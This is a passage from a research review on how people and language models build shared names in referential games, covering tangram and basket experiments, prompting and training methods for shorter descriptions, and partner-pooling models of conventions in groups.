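*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* can separate these two problems because partners kept the same role throughout. GPT-5.2 was the director in 17 pairs and the matcher in 22.

With the model as director, accuracy began at 85% and fell by about 15 percentage points per round, which would leave it at roughly 40% by the fourth. In the second round, the model's descriptions reused as many words from the previous round as human directors' descriptions did. In the third and fourth rounds, the model used more and more new words. It also described some baskets out of order.

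One matcher had trouble telling two bucket-shaped baskets apart. In the first round, the matcher said that two baskets fitted the description and asked for more detail. In the second, the matcher asked four questions about the band under the rim and the colour of the body. Both times, the matcher placed the basket correctly. In the third round, the model described a basket shaped like a cat's head instead, so the matcher put that in the slot. In the fourth, the model described another wrong basket, and the matcher replied "that was already placed". The model answered "Got it" and said that this was correct. Other matchers also asked questions at first, and some seemed to give up asking.

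Accuracy fell much faster with human matchers than in pairs of models, even though the same model directed in both. The matchers' replies might be part of the reason. When AI matchers repeated the description and the slot number, they gave the director a running record of its place in the sequence. A human matcher's "done" works well only if the director can keep count. No one has tested this explanation, but adding the slot number to each human reply would be an easy test.

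Pairs with a human director and a model matcher had the lowest first-round accuracy of the four kinds of pair, and their accuracy didn't improve. They also used the most words and turns in every round. Little of the extra talk came from the directors' descriptions, which were only about 100 content words per round longer than with a human matcher, or about 8 per basket. The rest was mostly other talk, including the model's frequent requests for confirmation.

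The model also tended to put back details the director had dropped. By the fourth round, the director who had taken up the model's word "feet" for the rabbit basket no longer mentioned the rabbit's red eyes, but the model still confirmed a rabbit "with red eyes and little feet".

### How people judged their partners

After the basket game, people rated their partner from 1 to 5 and placed them on a scale from 0 (definitely AI) to 100 (definitely human).

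| Average rating | Directors with a human partner | Matchers with a human partner | Directors with GPT-5.2 | Matchers with GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 4.69 | 4.81 | 2.59 | 2.76 |
| Helpfulness | 4.25 | 4.88 | 2.86 | 2.59 |
| Understanding | 4.53 | 4.63 | 2.55 | 3.18 |
| Adaptability | 4.63 | 4.69 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Improvement in collaboration | 4.47 | 4.88 | 2.77 | 2.12 |
| Human-likeness (0–100) | 73.5 | 81.0 | 11.4 | 14.1 |

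People who had the model as director gave the lowest rating when asked whether the collaboration had improved. This fits the steep fall in their accuracy.

In the first tangram experiment, 83% of people paired with GPT-5 thought their partner was an AI, as did 12% of people paired with a human. In the second, 12% of people paired with the model under ordinary instructions thought it was a person. When the model was told to be brief, 59% thought so, a rate that could be the result of guessing. People paired with humans identified them correctly 84% of the time.

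*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* suggests that people may recognise the model because it fails to build common ground. The 59% figure is evidence against this, because those pairs still did much worse than pairs of people. People seem to have judged mainly by style. But they noticed some difference in quality, since they rated the brief model above the ordinary one but below other people on helpfulness, adaptation and use of shared history.

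### Who takes up whose words

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) used a similar task in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, pairing each of 40 people with GPT-4.1 to solve puzzles. The director saw a pattern of four pieces, and the matcher had to build it from a set of 24. After a practice puzzle, each pair solved four more, with the same pieces in new arrangements. Half the people directed and half matched. In half of the pairs, the director could also see the matcher's board.

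Pairs completed more puzzles correctly when the director could see the board, but didn't improve from one puzzle to the next in either condition. Human directors used fewer words over time only when they could see the board. This fits the earlier finding that people shorten their descriptions once they have evidence that they've been understood.

Most of the phrases for the pieces came from GPT-4.1 alone. It kept repeating phrases like "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" when "the checkerboard" would have been enough. The partners shared few phrases, and the number fell from puzzle to puzzle, though the decline was reliable only when the director could see the board. The model also used most of the phrases that people used.

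People also started using the model's identifiers, as in "put ID0 on 0,0". Human directors could have learned these only from the model, which needed them to move the pieces. Some asked the model for a list of identifiers, and others had to remember which number went with which piece. Poelitz and colleagues see this as a possible conceptual pact, in which people adapted to the model's way of communicating.

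An identifier is an unusual pact because it picks out the piece without any agreement on how to see it, much like the tags that had leaked in the games between two copies of GPT-5. Using it was sensible for people who couldn't see the pieces and whose partner always understood the number. Adopting the person's words would have helped the model less, since it kept using identifiers and full descriptions together. The study had no pairs of people, so it can't show how unequal human partners would have been in the same task.

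The model also failed to keep some corrections. One person asked it to turn a cream piece 90 degrees, and in the next puzzle it placed the piece the wrong way again. When a person who was matching asked "is that right?", the model said it couldn't see the board and went on to the next piece.

### Accepting the wrong piece

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied whether people can rely on a model's signs that it has understood them. They replayed instructions from the recorded puzzles in which the person giving instructions could not see the board to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

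With pictures, the models asked for clarification after 3.5%, 16.7% and 6.2% of instructions respectively. Human matchers in the 1986 tangram experiment asked for more description in 36% of first-round placements, though they spoke aloud and had harder figures to match.

The models didn't always detect when an instruction was ambiguous. When the researchers made instructions vaguer, the models reported more uncertainty and acted less often. But when the researchers added similar-looking pieces to the board, the models tended to choose one of the lookalikes, and errors rose from 19% to 50% while reported uncertainty hardly changed. A matcher like this is unlikely to ask a clarifying question, and its partner can't tell from its confirmation whether it chose the right piece.

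The researchers then showed recorded exchanges to 210 people, who judged the placements from the director's position. Those who saw only GPT-4.1's original message accepted 78% of its wrong placements and couldn't tell right placements from wrong ones. Another group saw messages that also described the chosen piece precisely and expressed doubt on about half of the wrong placements. This group accepted 36% of the wrong placements and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

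However, the researchers had used the right answers to decide where to express doubt. When they used the model's own uncertainty instead, people became more doubtful in general without making better decisions. These people were judging recordings and couldn't ask questions, but the result helps explain why directors in live games let mistakes pass.

### Do people and models see the figures differently?

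Jones and colleagues think partners need a shared "interpretative stance", meaning compatible ways of seeing and categorising figures. Two people would share one, as would two copies of a model, but a person and a model would not. The main evidence is how each kind of pair described the tangrams.

| Pair | Analogy | Geometry | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 68% | 12% | 13% |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 5% | 38% | 57% |
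| Person and GPT-5 | 24% | 23% | 52% |
| Person and GPT-5 told to be brief and use analogies | 53% | 12% | 30% |

These figures describe how partners write, which is only indirect evidence of what they see. GPT-5 might recognise the skater and still list the triangles, because a longer description takes it no extra effort. In the last row, mixed pairs use analogies nearly as often as people do but still make many more mistakes. If the explanation is right, the extra mistakes must come from which analogies the partners choose or how they understand each other's.

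A better test is whether models and people find the same descriptions hard. Tan and colleagues compared four open models with people who read the same human games in the original order. Across descriptions, the correlation between each model's accuracy and people's was between 0.10 and 0.27, compared with 0.42 between two halves of the human group. So models have trouble with somewhat different descriptions than people do, although two groups of people don't agree closely either. When everyone read the games in reverse order, the best model's correlation was 0.40, not far below the human figure of 0.48.

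But a model can also fail because it perceives images poorly, rather than because it interprets them differently. The puzzle pieces had spirals, stripes and checkerboards, which need little interpretation. Even so, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 58% to 72% when Poelitz and colleagues replaced the pictures with written descriptions. GPT-5.5 improved by only three points, which could be chance. GPT-5 played the tangram games, so poor vision could explain some of its mistakes there.

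The gap also varies widely between models. In Wang and Rambow's test, GPT-5.5 was far behind people at understanding human tangram descriptions, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was close to them. Gemini's result suggests that people and models do not, in general, interpret tangrams in incompatible ways. Both mixed-pair experiments with live chat or tangrams used OpenAI models, so their results may not extend to a model that understands human descriptions well.

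Mixed pairs can also succeed in referential games that use artificial languages. In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) had people and language models play such games. All combinations of partners developed vocabularies that worked reliably, and the mixed pairs' vocabularies were more like people's than like the models'. Perhaps these games were easier because neither partner had long-standing habits about what the words meant.

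### Simpler explanations

Verbosity explains part of the problem, because people have to find the useful part of a long message, and a model that writes 50 words never offers a name they can adopt. But shorter messages improved accuracy only a little in the second tangram experiment. The extra instructions mainly changed how the model wrote, so they may not have improved its ability to understand people.

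Missing pictures could explain some of the basket results, since the model's prompt kept the old names but not the pictures they referred to. Missing pictures can't explain the low accuracy in the first round with a human director, when there were no earlier pictures to leave out. They also can't explain the tangram results, because Jones and colleagues kept the old pictures in the prompt. Zeng and colleagues later restored the pictures in the basket game, but only for pairs of models.

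People may also behave differently with a machine because they expect little of it. Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, in *The role of beliefs in lexical alignment*, tested this by telling participants that their partner was either a person or a computer, while a script produced the replies in both cases. According to *A model of rational interlocutors*, people reused more of their partner's words when they believed it was a computer, and more still when they believed it was a basic one. The same paper adds that newer studies with language models haven't found this extra reuse, presumably because people no longer think of computers as poor language users.

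Low expectations could explain why people wrote more to GPT-5 and adopted GPT-4.1's identifiers. They explain the errors poorly, because they should lead people to be more explicit and to reuse the model's words, both of which ought to reduce errors. Low expectations might still cause errors if they make people stop asking questions. In the second tangram experiment, more than half of the people with the brief model thought it was human, yet accuracy stayed low. But they gave this opinion after the game and may have believed something different while playing.

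### An experiment to separate the explanations

The most useful change would be to choose tangrams by how people and the model name them. Before the game, researchers would ask many people, and the model in many separate sessions, to name each tangram. They would then select a matched set, where most people and most model sessions give a tangram the same name, such as "crab", and a split set, where the most common name differs, such as "crab" among people and "house" across model sessions. People's names should be as consistent with each other in one set as in the other, and so should the model's, so that neither set is harder for two people or for two copies of the model.

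Mixed pairs, pairs of people and pairs of models would each play with both sets in a single game. The researchers would independently vary whether both partners have a word limit, whether the prompt keeps old pictures, and whether people are told their partner is a person or an AI. Some of these labels would be false, so the researchers would need to explain this to participants afterwards. The model would have to write in a human style for people to believe the labels.

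| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| People and models interpret the figures differently | Mixed pairs fall behind mainly on the split set, even with short messages and old pictures |
| The model sees poorly | The model makes many errors on both sets, even with full descriptions that people understand |
| The model writes too much | A word limit closes most of the gap on both sets |
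| The model has lost the old pictures | Keeping them closes the gap from the second round on, but not in the first |
| People expect little of a machine | Results depend on what people are told about the partner, whoever the partner is |

A perception check would make the result on the split set easier to interpret. If the model calls a figure "house" but picks it correctly when someone says "crab", it can recognize the figure as people do but defaults to another name. Failure in the game would then mean that the model doesn't change its default name to suit a partner.

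The experiment should also include pairs of people who gave a figure different names beforehand. If these pairs still agree on a name and mixed pairs don't, different starting views can't fully explain why the mixed pairs fail to agree.

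## Getting models to shorten by instruction and by training

Pairs of models usually keep writing long descriptions unless someone intervenes. Researchers can ask for shorter descriptions in the prompt or change the models' weights through training. An instruction is quicker to try, but the result is harder to interpret because a short name may only show that the model follows instructions.

### A general principle and a direct order

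The two 2026 studies that disagreed about whether pairs of models form pacts had used different prompts. The basket study gave models only a general principle of brevity, while the tangram study also tried direct orders. Zeng and colleagues, who include researchers from both studies, tested whether the prompts explained the disagreement by trying both kinds in the same basket game. They ran 40 five-round sessions, ten for each combination of prompt and model, each pairing two copies of the same model, either GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5.

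The prompt asked for descriptions "AS SHORT AS POSSIBLE" and told the director to use a single word or a short phrase after a few rounds. The stated reason was that the partner was waiting while each message was sent at half a second per character, although the partner (the matcher) was another copy of the model.

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Words per round with the principle | 1,251 | 710 |
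| Words per round with the order | about 465 | about 173 |
| Reduction | 63% | 76% |
| Final accuracy with the order | 92.5% | 97.5% |

When instructed to shorten its referring expressions, GPT-5.5 cut them from 58.8 content words in the first round to 32.7 in the fifth. Relative overlap reached 1.00, so every content word in a late description came from the description before it. GPT-5.2 also shortened its descriptions, but Zeng and colleagues suggest that this reduced its accuracy. The evidence for a trade-off is thin, because the final scores differ by only six errors. Out of 120 placements (ten sessions of twelve baskets), GPT-5.2 got nine wrong and GPT-5.5 got three wrong, and swapping two baskets counts as two errors.

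GPT-5.5's descriptions were also short from the start. Pairs used about five content words per basket in the first round, before they had any history to rely on, and were still accurate. Much of the brevity therefore came from writing concisely for any reader, and only the later drop, from about five words to fewer than three, could have depended on earlier rounds.

The two prompts differed in several other ways:

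- With the principle, the director had to list each basket's features and likely confusions before writing a message. The order came with no such list.
- With the principle, the director had to encourage the matcher to confirm each placement, and the matcher had to explain which features it was using. With the order, the matcher only had to say that it had placed the basket, or ask a question if it was unsure.
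- With the order, the director had to write casually, perhaps with slang or spelling mistakes, and try to pass as human.

Most of these differences would make conversations longer under the principle, even if neither prompt had mentioned brevity. The reductions of 63% and 76% are therefore the effect of the whole prompt, and Zeng and colleagues propose a further condition that would change only the order to shorten. Their main conclusion still seems right about length. The same models, playing the same game with the same baskets, wrote at length under one prompt and briefly under the other, so the choice of baskets or tangrams can't explain why the earlier studies disagreed.

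Jones and colleagues found much the same with tangrams. When two copies of GPT-5 were told to be brief and use analogies, they wrote messages about as short as people's, with very high accuracy and overlap. One description began as "leaping dancer" plus a list of the shapes that made up the head, arms and leg, and was later shortened to "leaping dancer". The researchers revised the prompt until games between two models looked like this, so the short messages are not a finding in themselves. The accuracy and overlap are more informative, although these games were not part of the preregistered plan.

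### How much a model needs to hear

Smaller and older models needed more detailed instructions. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (Hua, Wang and Artzi, 2025) used a version of the game with words in place of pictures, so that poor vision could not affect the results. The partners see the names of four related things, such as a laundry basket, a cleaning bucket, a dustpan and a kitchen broom. The director must describe one without using any of those words. Each game has six rounds.

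They tried five prompts with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B:

1. A principle, which said that every word has a cost and that a shorter message is better if it is enough, produced almost no shortening.
2. A hint to think about how the amount of information needed might change made three of the models shorten to some extent, but they kept changing their words.
3. An order to make messages shorter every round produced much shorter messages, but three of the four models still kept changing their words.
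4. An order to take the important words from earlier messages, and to keep a message once it could get no shorter, produced short and stable names.
5. A definition of convention formation with three worked examples produced less stable wording than people's in every model except Claude.

This agrees with what Hua and Artzi found with photographs a year earlier. GPT-5.5 seems to need less help. Both prompts in the basket game encouraged reusing words only mildly, such as with a line about carrying forward useful names. When told to be brief, GPT-5.5 still reused its earlier words completely.

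Hua and colleagues also object that an instruction written for a game is of little use outside it. The prompt with worked examples was the least tied to the game of the five, so they tried it on a second task, in which a model answers questions about a document. The prompt made the models' repeated mentions only slightly more concise.

### Is a name on command a pact?

Suppose a site manager tells two electricians to keep their radio messages short, and they end up calling one fuse box "the noisy one". They chose the name themselves, and a newcomer wouldn't know which box they meant, so it would be odd to deny that they have a pact. The instruction to GPT-5.5 likewise didn't specify what to call each basket. On this view, the instruction takes the place of people's wish to save effort, and the partners still have to find a name that works.

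One argument against treating the models' short names as evidence of shared conventions is that people shorten a description because they have reason to think they now see the thing in the same way. A director told to use one or two words will do so whether or not it has any sign that the matcher shares its view. Zeng and colleagues write that "entrainment is not simply compression", and they doubt that the models' short names come from anything like human common ground. The matcher may also have understood the name from the start. Wang and colleagues warn that two copies of a model share a vocabulary from training, and nobody needs a history of earlier rounds to work out what "rect picnic" means in a set with one rectangular picnic basket, because the name describes the basket.

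Whether a short name reflects a pact probably depends less on why the partners shortened it than on what people need to know to understand it. The electricians have a pact because their name works only for people who know how they have used it, and the same could be true of a name shortened on instruction. But an instruction to be brief weakens the evidence from a fall in description length, which would otherwise suggest that the partners are relying on their history. After such an instruction, the fall shows very little, so the case for a pact has to rest on other tests.

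One simple test is to add a new basket in the fifth round. If the director is relying on history, it should describe this basket in full while using short names for the rest. If it is only following an order about later rounds, it should use two words for the new basket as well. The prompt that Zeng and colleagues used mentions both later rounds and images the director has seen a few times, so a director that was only following the prompt could also treat the new basket differently. An order that mentioned only the round number would make the test fair.

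Another option is to compare how a model describes a figure after a success and after a failure with that figure. When GPT-5 was told to be brief and played with people, it reused more of a description that had worked than of one that had failed, which is some evidence that it used its history. This test would be hard to interpret in the basket game because the prompt allowed longer descriptions when the matcher kept getting a basket wrong.

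### Updating the weights during the game

Models can also be trained to shorten their messages instead of being instructed to. An early method updated the model's weights during the game. Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues (2019), in *Continual Adaptation for Efficient Machine Communication*, started with a network that writes captions for photographs. It could act as director by captioning the target, or as matcher by working out which of four photographs was most likely to get the caption it had received.

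After a reference, the program took six small training steps to increase

*f* = log *P*(*u* | *o*) + 0.1 log *P*(*o* | *u*) − 0.5 *K*,

where *u* is the description and *o* is the target. The first term makes this description a more likely caption for the target. The second makes the target more likely than the other three photographs, given the description. *K* measures how far the network's captions for unrelated photographs have drifted from the original ones, so subtracting it discourages the network from forgetting what it knew. (A further term, with a weight of 0.3, repeats earlier references from the same game.)

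The program also trained on each noun phrase inside a description. If "two men are sitting on a bench" worked, "two men" and "a bench" became more likely too. Without this step, a success would have made only the whole sentence more likely.

The network played as matcher with 57 people, using sets of similar photographs that it had trouble telling apart. Its accuracy rose from 37% in the first round to 93% in the sixth (chance was 25%). The researchers then gave the same descriptions to a network whose weights stayed fixed, and it didn't improve, so the gain didn't come from people gradually finding words that the original network could understand.

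As director, the network played with another 53 people and updated its weights only after a correct choice. It shortened "A living room filled with lots of furniture" to "living room", and accuracy stayed high. The four photographs in these games came from different categories, so a stranger would have understood "living room" too, which weakens this as evidence of a pact. The network's early descriptions were wordy because it was trained on wordy captions.

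In simulated games, the network was easy to train to be brief, but it also needed to learn which words to keep and which pictures to rule out. When Hawkins and colleagues replaced the noun phrases with a penalty on length, the network just cut off the ends of its sentences. By the sixth round, "a couple of zebra standing next to trees" had become "a couple", and the description of a group of people on a beach had become "a group". When they removed the second term of the formula and used similar photographs, the network often gave several of them the same one-word name.

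### Learning from television scripts

Later methods train the model beforehand and leave its weights fixed during the game. Hua and colleagues wanted a general habit of shortening, so they used no games in training. They took examples from 2,000 scripts of television series, in these steps:

1. A program finds chains of phrases that refer to the same thing. In an episode of *Frasier*, for instance, the title character mentions "the Seattle Christmas parade" and later calls it "the parade".
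2. For the later mention, the researchers make a pair of possible continuations. The preferred one keeps the short phrase from the script, and the other repeats the long phrase. There are 11,106 such pairs.
3. For the first mention, they do the reverse. The preferred continuation has the long phrase, and the other has the short phrase too early. There are 10,135 of these.
4. They put a special marker before each repeated mention, and add pairs that favour using the marker in the right places.
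5. In a first stage of training, the model learns when to write the marker, while a penalty keeps its predictions for all other words close to the original ones.
6. In a second stage, it learns from the pairs.

The third step addresses the problem that the instruction to GPT-5.5 created. A model that learned only to prefer short phrases might say "the parade" to someone who had never heard of it. With both kinds of pair, the model has to learn to be brief only about things that have already come up.

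For the second stage, let π₀(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the model originally gave to a continuation *y* after the context *x*, and π(*y* | *x*) the probability it gives now. The model's change of mind about *y* is

*r*(*y*) = 0.1 log [π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)].

If *w* is the preferred continuation and *l* the other one, training lowers

*L* = −σ(*r*(*w*)) + σ(*r*(*l*)),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. Before training, both changes are zero and so is *L*. If the preferred continuation becomes twice as likely and the other half as likely, *L* falls to about −0.035. A more common method, direct preference optimisation, looks only at the gap between the two. That gap can widen even while the preferred continuation becomes less likely, especially when the two differ by a single phrase, as they do here. The formula above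 rewards each change separately.

### Results in two unfamiliar tasks

Hua and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B in this way and tested them as directors in the word game, with GPT-4o-mini as matcher. From the first round to the sixth, Gemma's messages shrank from 42.1 to 31.0 characters (26%) and Llama's from 48.4 to 41.6 (14%). Both models also introduced fewer new words as the game went on, and their accuracy rose to nearly that of the untrained versions.

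People's descriptions were 17.3 characters long by the end. This is a fairly demanding comparison because it excludes about a third of the human directors, who kept changing their descriptions. The researchers think these directors had misunderstood the task.

In one of Gemma's games, the name for a cleaning bucket came to depend on the game's history. Gemma first described the bucket as a yellow container with a handle and a blue sponge inside. The game has no pictures, so Gemma had invented the colours and the sponge. The matcher chose correctly anyway, and later "the yellow container" was enough. The words "cleaning bucket" don't suggest yellow, so a newcomer could only have guessed between the bucket and the laundry basket. In the same game, Gemma called the laundry basket "the big, open container with the handle", which the matcher at first took to mean the bucket. From the fourth round,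 the even vaguer "the container with the handle" worked, presumably because the matcher could now tell from the record what Gemma meant.

The second task used 481 moments from conversations in which people ask about government services and a human assistant answers from a document. At each moment, the assistant had used a shorter phrase for something already mentioned. The model had to write the answer itself, and GPT-4o judged whether the trained or untrained version referred back more concisely. Trained Gemma won 121 comparisons and lost 45, and trained Llama won 135 and lost 46. Most of the rest were ties.

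This is good evidence that the habit carries over to conversations that don't resemble television scripts. But the judge assessed only conciseness, not whether a reader would understand the shorter phrase. The test also contains no first mentions, where a short phrase would be a mistake, so a model that was too brief everywhere could have done well.

The marker seems important for carrying the habit over to the game. Gemma trained on the preference pairs alone, without the marker or the first stage of training, did about as well as the full version on the document task, but its messages got longer in the word game. With only ordinary training on the preferred continuations, it repeated its first message throughout. The full method didn't damage the models' general abilities much. Gemma's score on a broad test rose by 0.2 points and Llama's fell by 0.8.

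### Learning from simulated games

Television scripts show how people shorten, but no one in training has to work out what a phrase refers to. Vaduguru and colleagues took the opposite approach. Their training examples contain no human conversations with repeated references, and a model listener decides what works:

1. A speaker model and a listener model see the same four pictures and the record of the game so far.
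2. The program picks a target, and the speaker writes four different descriptions of it.
3. The listener guesses the target from each description separately.
4. The program adds one of the four descriptions, with the listener's guess, to the record, and moves on to the next target. A game has 20 references, five for each picture.
5. After several hundred games, the researchers turn the descriptions into preference pairs and train the speaker on them.

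A description wins if it is the shortest of those that succeeded. Let *V* be the set of four candidates for a target *c*, where each candidate *t* consists of a description *u*(*t*) and the listener's guess *l*(*t*). With |*u*| as the number of words, the winner is

*w* = argmin |*u*(*t*)|, over all *t* in *V* with *l*(*t*) = *c*.

The training pairs are then

{(*w*, *t*) : *t* ∈ *V*, and |*u*(*t*)| > |*u*(*w*)| or *l*(*t*) ≠ *c*}.

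Suppose the speaker describes a tangram as "kneeling man with triangle tail", "kneeling man facing left", "kneeling man" and "man", and the listener fails to identify it only when given "man". "Kneeling man" is then paired with each of the other three as the preferred description. It is preferred to the first two because it is shorter, and to "man" because the listener identified the tangram from it.

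The speaker then learns from these pairs through a method called identity preference optimisation. In its standard form, it minimises

(log [π(*w*) / π₀(*w*)] − log [π(*t*) / π₀(*t*)] − 1/(2*β*))²,

where π₀ and π are again the probabilities before and after training. The squared term is smallest when the winner has gained on the loser by a fixed amount, 1/(2*β*), so the speaker has no reason to keep pushing the two apart. The researchers set *β* to 0.3.

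Under this objective, the program compares each description only with others from the same moment in the game, and never rewards the speaker for reusing a word or writing less than in earlier rounds. The speaker can learn to shorten its descriptions as the game goes on only because the same short description is more likely to succeed once the listener has the record of earlier ones. People shorten for a similar reason, which makes the result more interesting than if the model were following an instruction to shorten.

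### What people made of the trained speakers

Vaduguru and colleagues tested the speakers with people, using pictures from outside the training set. Over the tangram games, messages became 29% shorter and people's success rose by 27%. With photographs, messages became 41% shorter and success rose by about 15%. The speaker dropped "with triangle tail" from one tangram's description without confusing the listener. When two photographs in a set showed kites, it settled on a name that didn't mention kites.

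The partners' growing history only partly explains why success rises. A speaker trained on success alone was more accurate than the one trained on both, but it didn't improve during the game. The combined training may have made the first descriptions a little too short, leaving more room to improve.

Both parts of the objective were necessary. When it included only success, messages became 7% longer over the game. When it included only cost, messages were short, but a GPT-5-mini listener's accuracy on photographs dropped almost to chance. The researchers didn't test the cost-only speaker with people, who would presumably have done no better.

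The shortening also depends on how the speaker picks words. When it always wrote the most probable next word, it described a tangram the same way every time the figure came up, even after the combined training, so the researchers had to add some randomness. Messages shortened less with Pixtral, another model of similar size, whose messages about photographs became 13% shorter.

### Short messages without any history

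Training can also shorten messages when there is no earlier conversation to build on. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, Wright and Suhr (2026) trained Molmo, a 7-billion-parameter model, to describe one object in a photograph. Each photograph appeared once, and people listened to the description and clicked on the object. The table shows some of the results.

| Speaker | Words | People's success |
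|---|---|---|
| Molmo before training | 15.4 | 75.2% |
| Reward for success with a machine listener | 18.1 | 86.0% |
| Reward only for words up to the listener's first correct guess | 2.0 | 66.8% |
| Reward for words that bring the estimated gaze closer to the object | 4.0 | 75.5% |
| Reward for all words if the estimated gaze reaches the object | 9.5 | 80.0% |
| Human descriptions | 3.4 | 92.5% |

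The first reward, which counted only success, again made messages longer. The second gave brevity too much weight and relied on a machine listener in training. As a result, on a combined score for length and success, this speaker did better than untrained Molmo with a machine listener but slightly worse with people. For the last two speakers, Wright and Suhr used a listener model that estimates where a person would look after each word. Its reactions were closer to a person's, and the short messages it encouraged were easier for people to follow.

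Molmo's descriptions went from 15 words to four even though it shared no history with its listeners, so a trained model's brevity is not evidence of a shared convention. Vaduguru and colleagues report better evidence, because within a single game the same speaker used fewer words for a picture the last time it came up than the first.

### Choosing between the routes

| Route | What it needs | What it changes | Where it has worked |
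|---|---|---|---|
| An order in the prompt | A capable model, and wording for the particular game | One session | Copies of one model; shorter messages but less success with people |
| Updates during the game | Access to the weights, and time to train after each reference | The weights, for one partner | People, with the network in either role |
| Training on scripts | Written dialogue and a program that links repeated mentions | The weights, for good | Two tasks unlike the training data, with a machine as matcher or judge |
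| Training in simulated games | A listener model that is good at the task, and a measure of cost | The weights, for good | New pictures of the same kinds, with people and with another model |

Instruction is the sensible choice if the only goal is to get two copies of a strong model to use fewer words. The simulated games are more useful for studying whether short names can arise from the needs of the conversation, because the speaker is neither shown a name becoming shorter nor told to shorten one. Their main weakness is that the habit may not transfer to other tasks. Vaduguru and colleagues trained separate speakers for photographs and tangrams, and tested neither outside the game. The script method has better results on new tasks, but Hua and colleagues did not test their trained models with human matchers. Their pilot study found that GPT-4o-mini is a fair substitute for a human matcher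 when the director is human, but this doesn't show how well people would follow a model director that invents details such as yellow buckets.

All four routes can produce a name that no longer singles out its target. Some pairs of models given the order kept "dark round basket" although several baskets fitted it, even though the prompt told the director to consider which other baskets a description might suit. In the word game, trained Gemma sometimes made up locations, such as "the thing that is on the left" for a washer dryer, and the matcher chose wrongly. This is probably a weakness of learning from scripts, because a phrase counts as good if a scriptwriter used it, and no listener checks whether it picks out one thing among four. The simulated games include that check, but its reliability depends on the listener, and a copy of the speaker could accept names that would puzzle a person.

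These studies show little about how models recover when a short name fails. A human director usually adds something or tries another description. The network that updated its weights during the game did so as director only after successes, so it learned nothing from its errors in that role. Hua and colleagues leave the return to fuller language for future work. The simulated games could in principle teach it, because a longer description wins whenever the shorter ones fail, but the published results are averages over rounds and don't show what the speaker did after a mistake. The listeners in these games also couldn't ask a question or offer a better name, so the trained speakers have had no practice with exchanges like the one in which the matcher said "the guy that's pointing to the left again?"

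## From pairs to groups of agents

A pair's name for a tangram becomes a convention only if it spreads to other agents, so that two agents that have never met can use it and expect to be understood. Testing for this requires several changes of partner. A name can't spread if the same two agents always play together, however long they play, and replacing the matcher once doesn't spread it far enough.

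Changing partners can also affect which conventions people adopt. *Instituting interaction* describes an experiment in which people guided each other through mazes, either always with the same partner or in a community whose members changed partners. People began by describing a maze's shapes or the route through it, and some moved on to coordinates such as "A1". The communities were more likely than the isolated pairs to settle on coordinates, which work in any maze.

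### Separate beliefs, partly pooled

In *From partners to populations*, Hawkins and colleagues ask how a speaker can adapt to one partner and still use some of what she learned with the next. If she had a single set of word meanings for everyone (complete pooling), she would keep using her short names with a stranger, which people don't do. If she learned each partner's meanings separately (no pooling), she would start from nothing with each new partner, and a community would never settle on shared names.

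They propose partial pooling, in which the speaker has a belief about each partner and another about people in general. The general belief is her starting point with a stranger, and each partner she meets changes it a little. Let *φ*ₖ be what words mean to partner *k*, Θ how those meanings are spread across the community, and *D*ₖ what she has seen partner *k* do. Then

*P*(*φ*ₖ, Θ | *D*ₖ) ∝ *P*(*D*ₖ | *φ*ₖ) *P*(*φ*ₖ | Θ) *P*(Θ).

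The terms on the right are how well a set of meanings explains this partner's behaviour, how common that set would be in the community, and what she already believed about the community.

Suppose that two tangrams, A and B, could both pass for a skater. A director has no idea what share of people would take "skater" to mean A, so she gives her first partner a 1/2 chance of doing so. She then learns beyond doubt that he means A. If every share was equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule raises the chance for her second partner to 2/3. After *n* partners who all mean A, the chance for the next one is

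(1 + *n*) / (2 + *n*).

To see how this affects her descriptions, suppose a ten-word description works with anyone 95% of the time, and she counts each word as equivalent to a 2-percentage-point drop in the chance of success. The long description is then worth 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75, and the one-word name is worth its chance of success minus 0.02.

| New partner | Chance that "skater" means A | Value of the name | Value of the long description | First description |
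|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.75 | Long |
| Second | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.75 | Long |
| Third | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.75 | Long |
| Fourth | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.75 | Short |

With complete pooling, she would have used the short name with her second partner, whereas with no pooling she would still be using the long description with her fourth. If her first partner came back, she would return to "skater" at once, because the name has a value of 0.98 with him.

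Suppose that people pick the figure they associate with a name nine times out of ten, and that the fourth partner hears "skater" and picks B. Her estimate of the chance that he associates "skater" with A drops from 0.80 to 0.31, so his single choice outweighs what she learned from three other people. Her estimate for a fifth partner drops only to 0.72, because the fourth may just be unusual.

How fast a name carries over to new partners depends on how alike the director expects people to be. The general formula is (*λ*/2 + *n*) / (*λ* + *n*), and the example uses *λ* = 2. A director who expects near-unanimity (*λ* = 0.2) would go from 0.50 to 0.92 after one partner, while one who expects an even split (*λ* = 20) would only reach 0.52. Hawkins and colleagues also set *λ* to 2, but their speakers are less sure of their starting point and use a different formula to weigh the effort of producing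 words.

### What happens in human groups

To test this, Hawkins and colleagues put 92 people into 23 groups of four. Each person played with the other three in turn, going through the same four tangrams four times with each partner. A coloured avatar showed who the partner was.

Descriptions got shorter as each pair worked together, got longer again when partners changed, and started out shorter with each new partner. If the researchers used natural logarithms, descriptions were about 54% longer just after a partner change than just before it, and opening descriptions were about 18% shorter with each successive partner. In simulations with many different settings, only partial pooling consistently produced both the increase after a partner change and the gradual shortening.

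Names also spread across pairs, so people who were not currently playing together came to use more of the same words, while agreement between current partners stayed high. In the simulations with complete pooling, agreement between partners fell from 99% to 85% at the first change of partner, because speakers kept using the names they had used with their old partner. Agreement between human partners showed no such fall.

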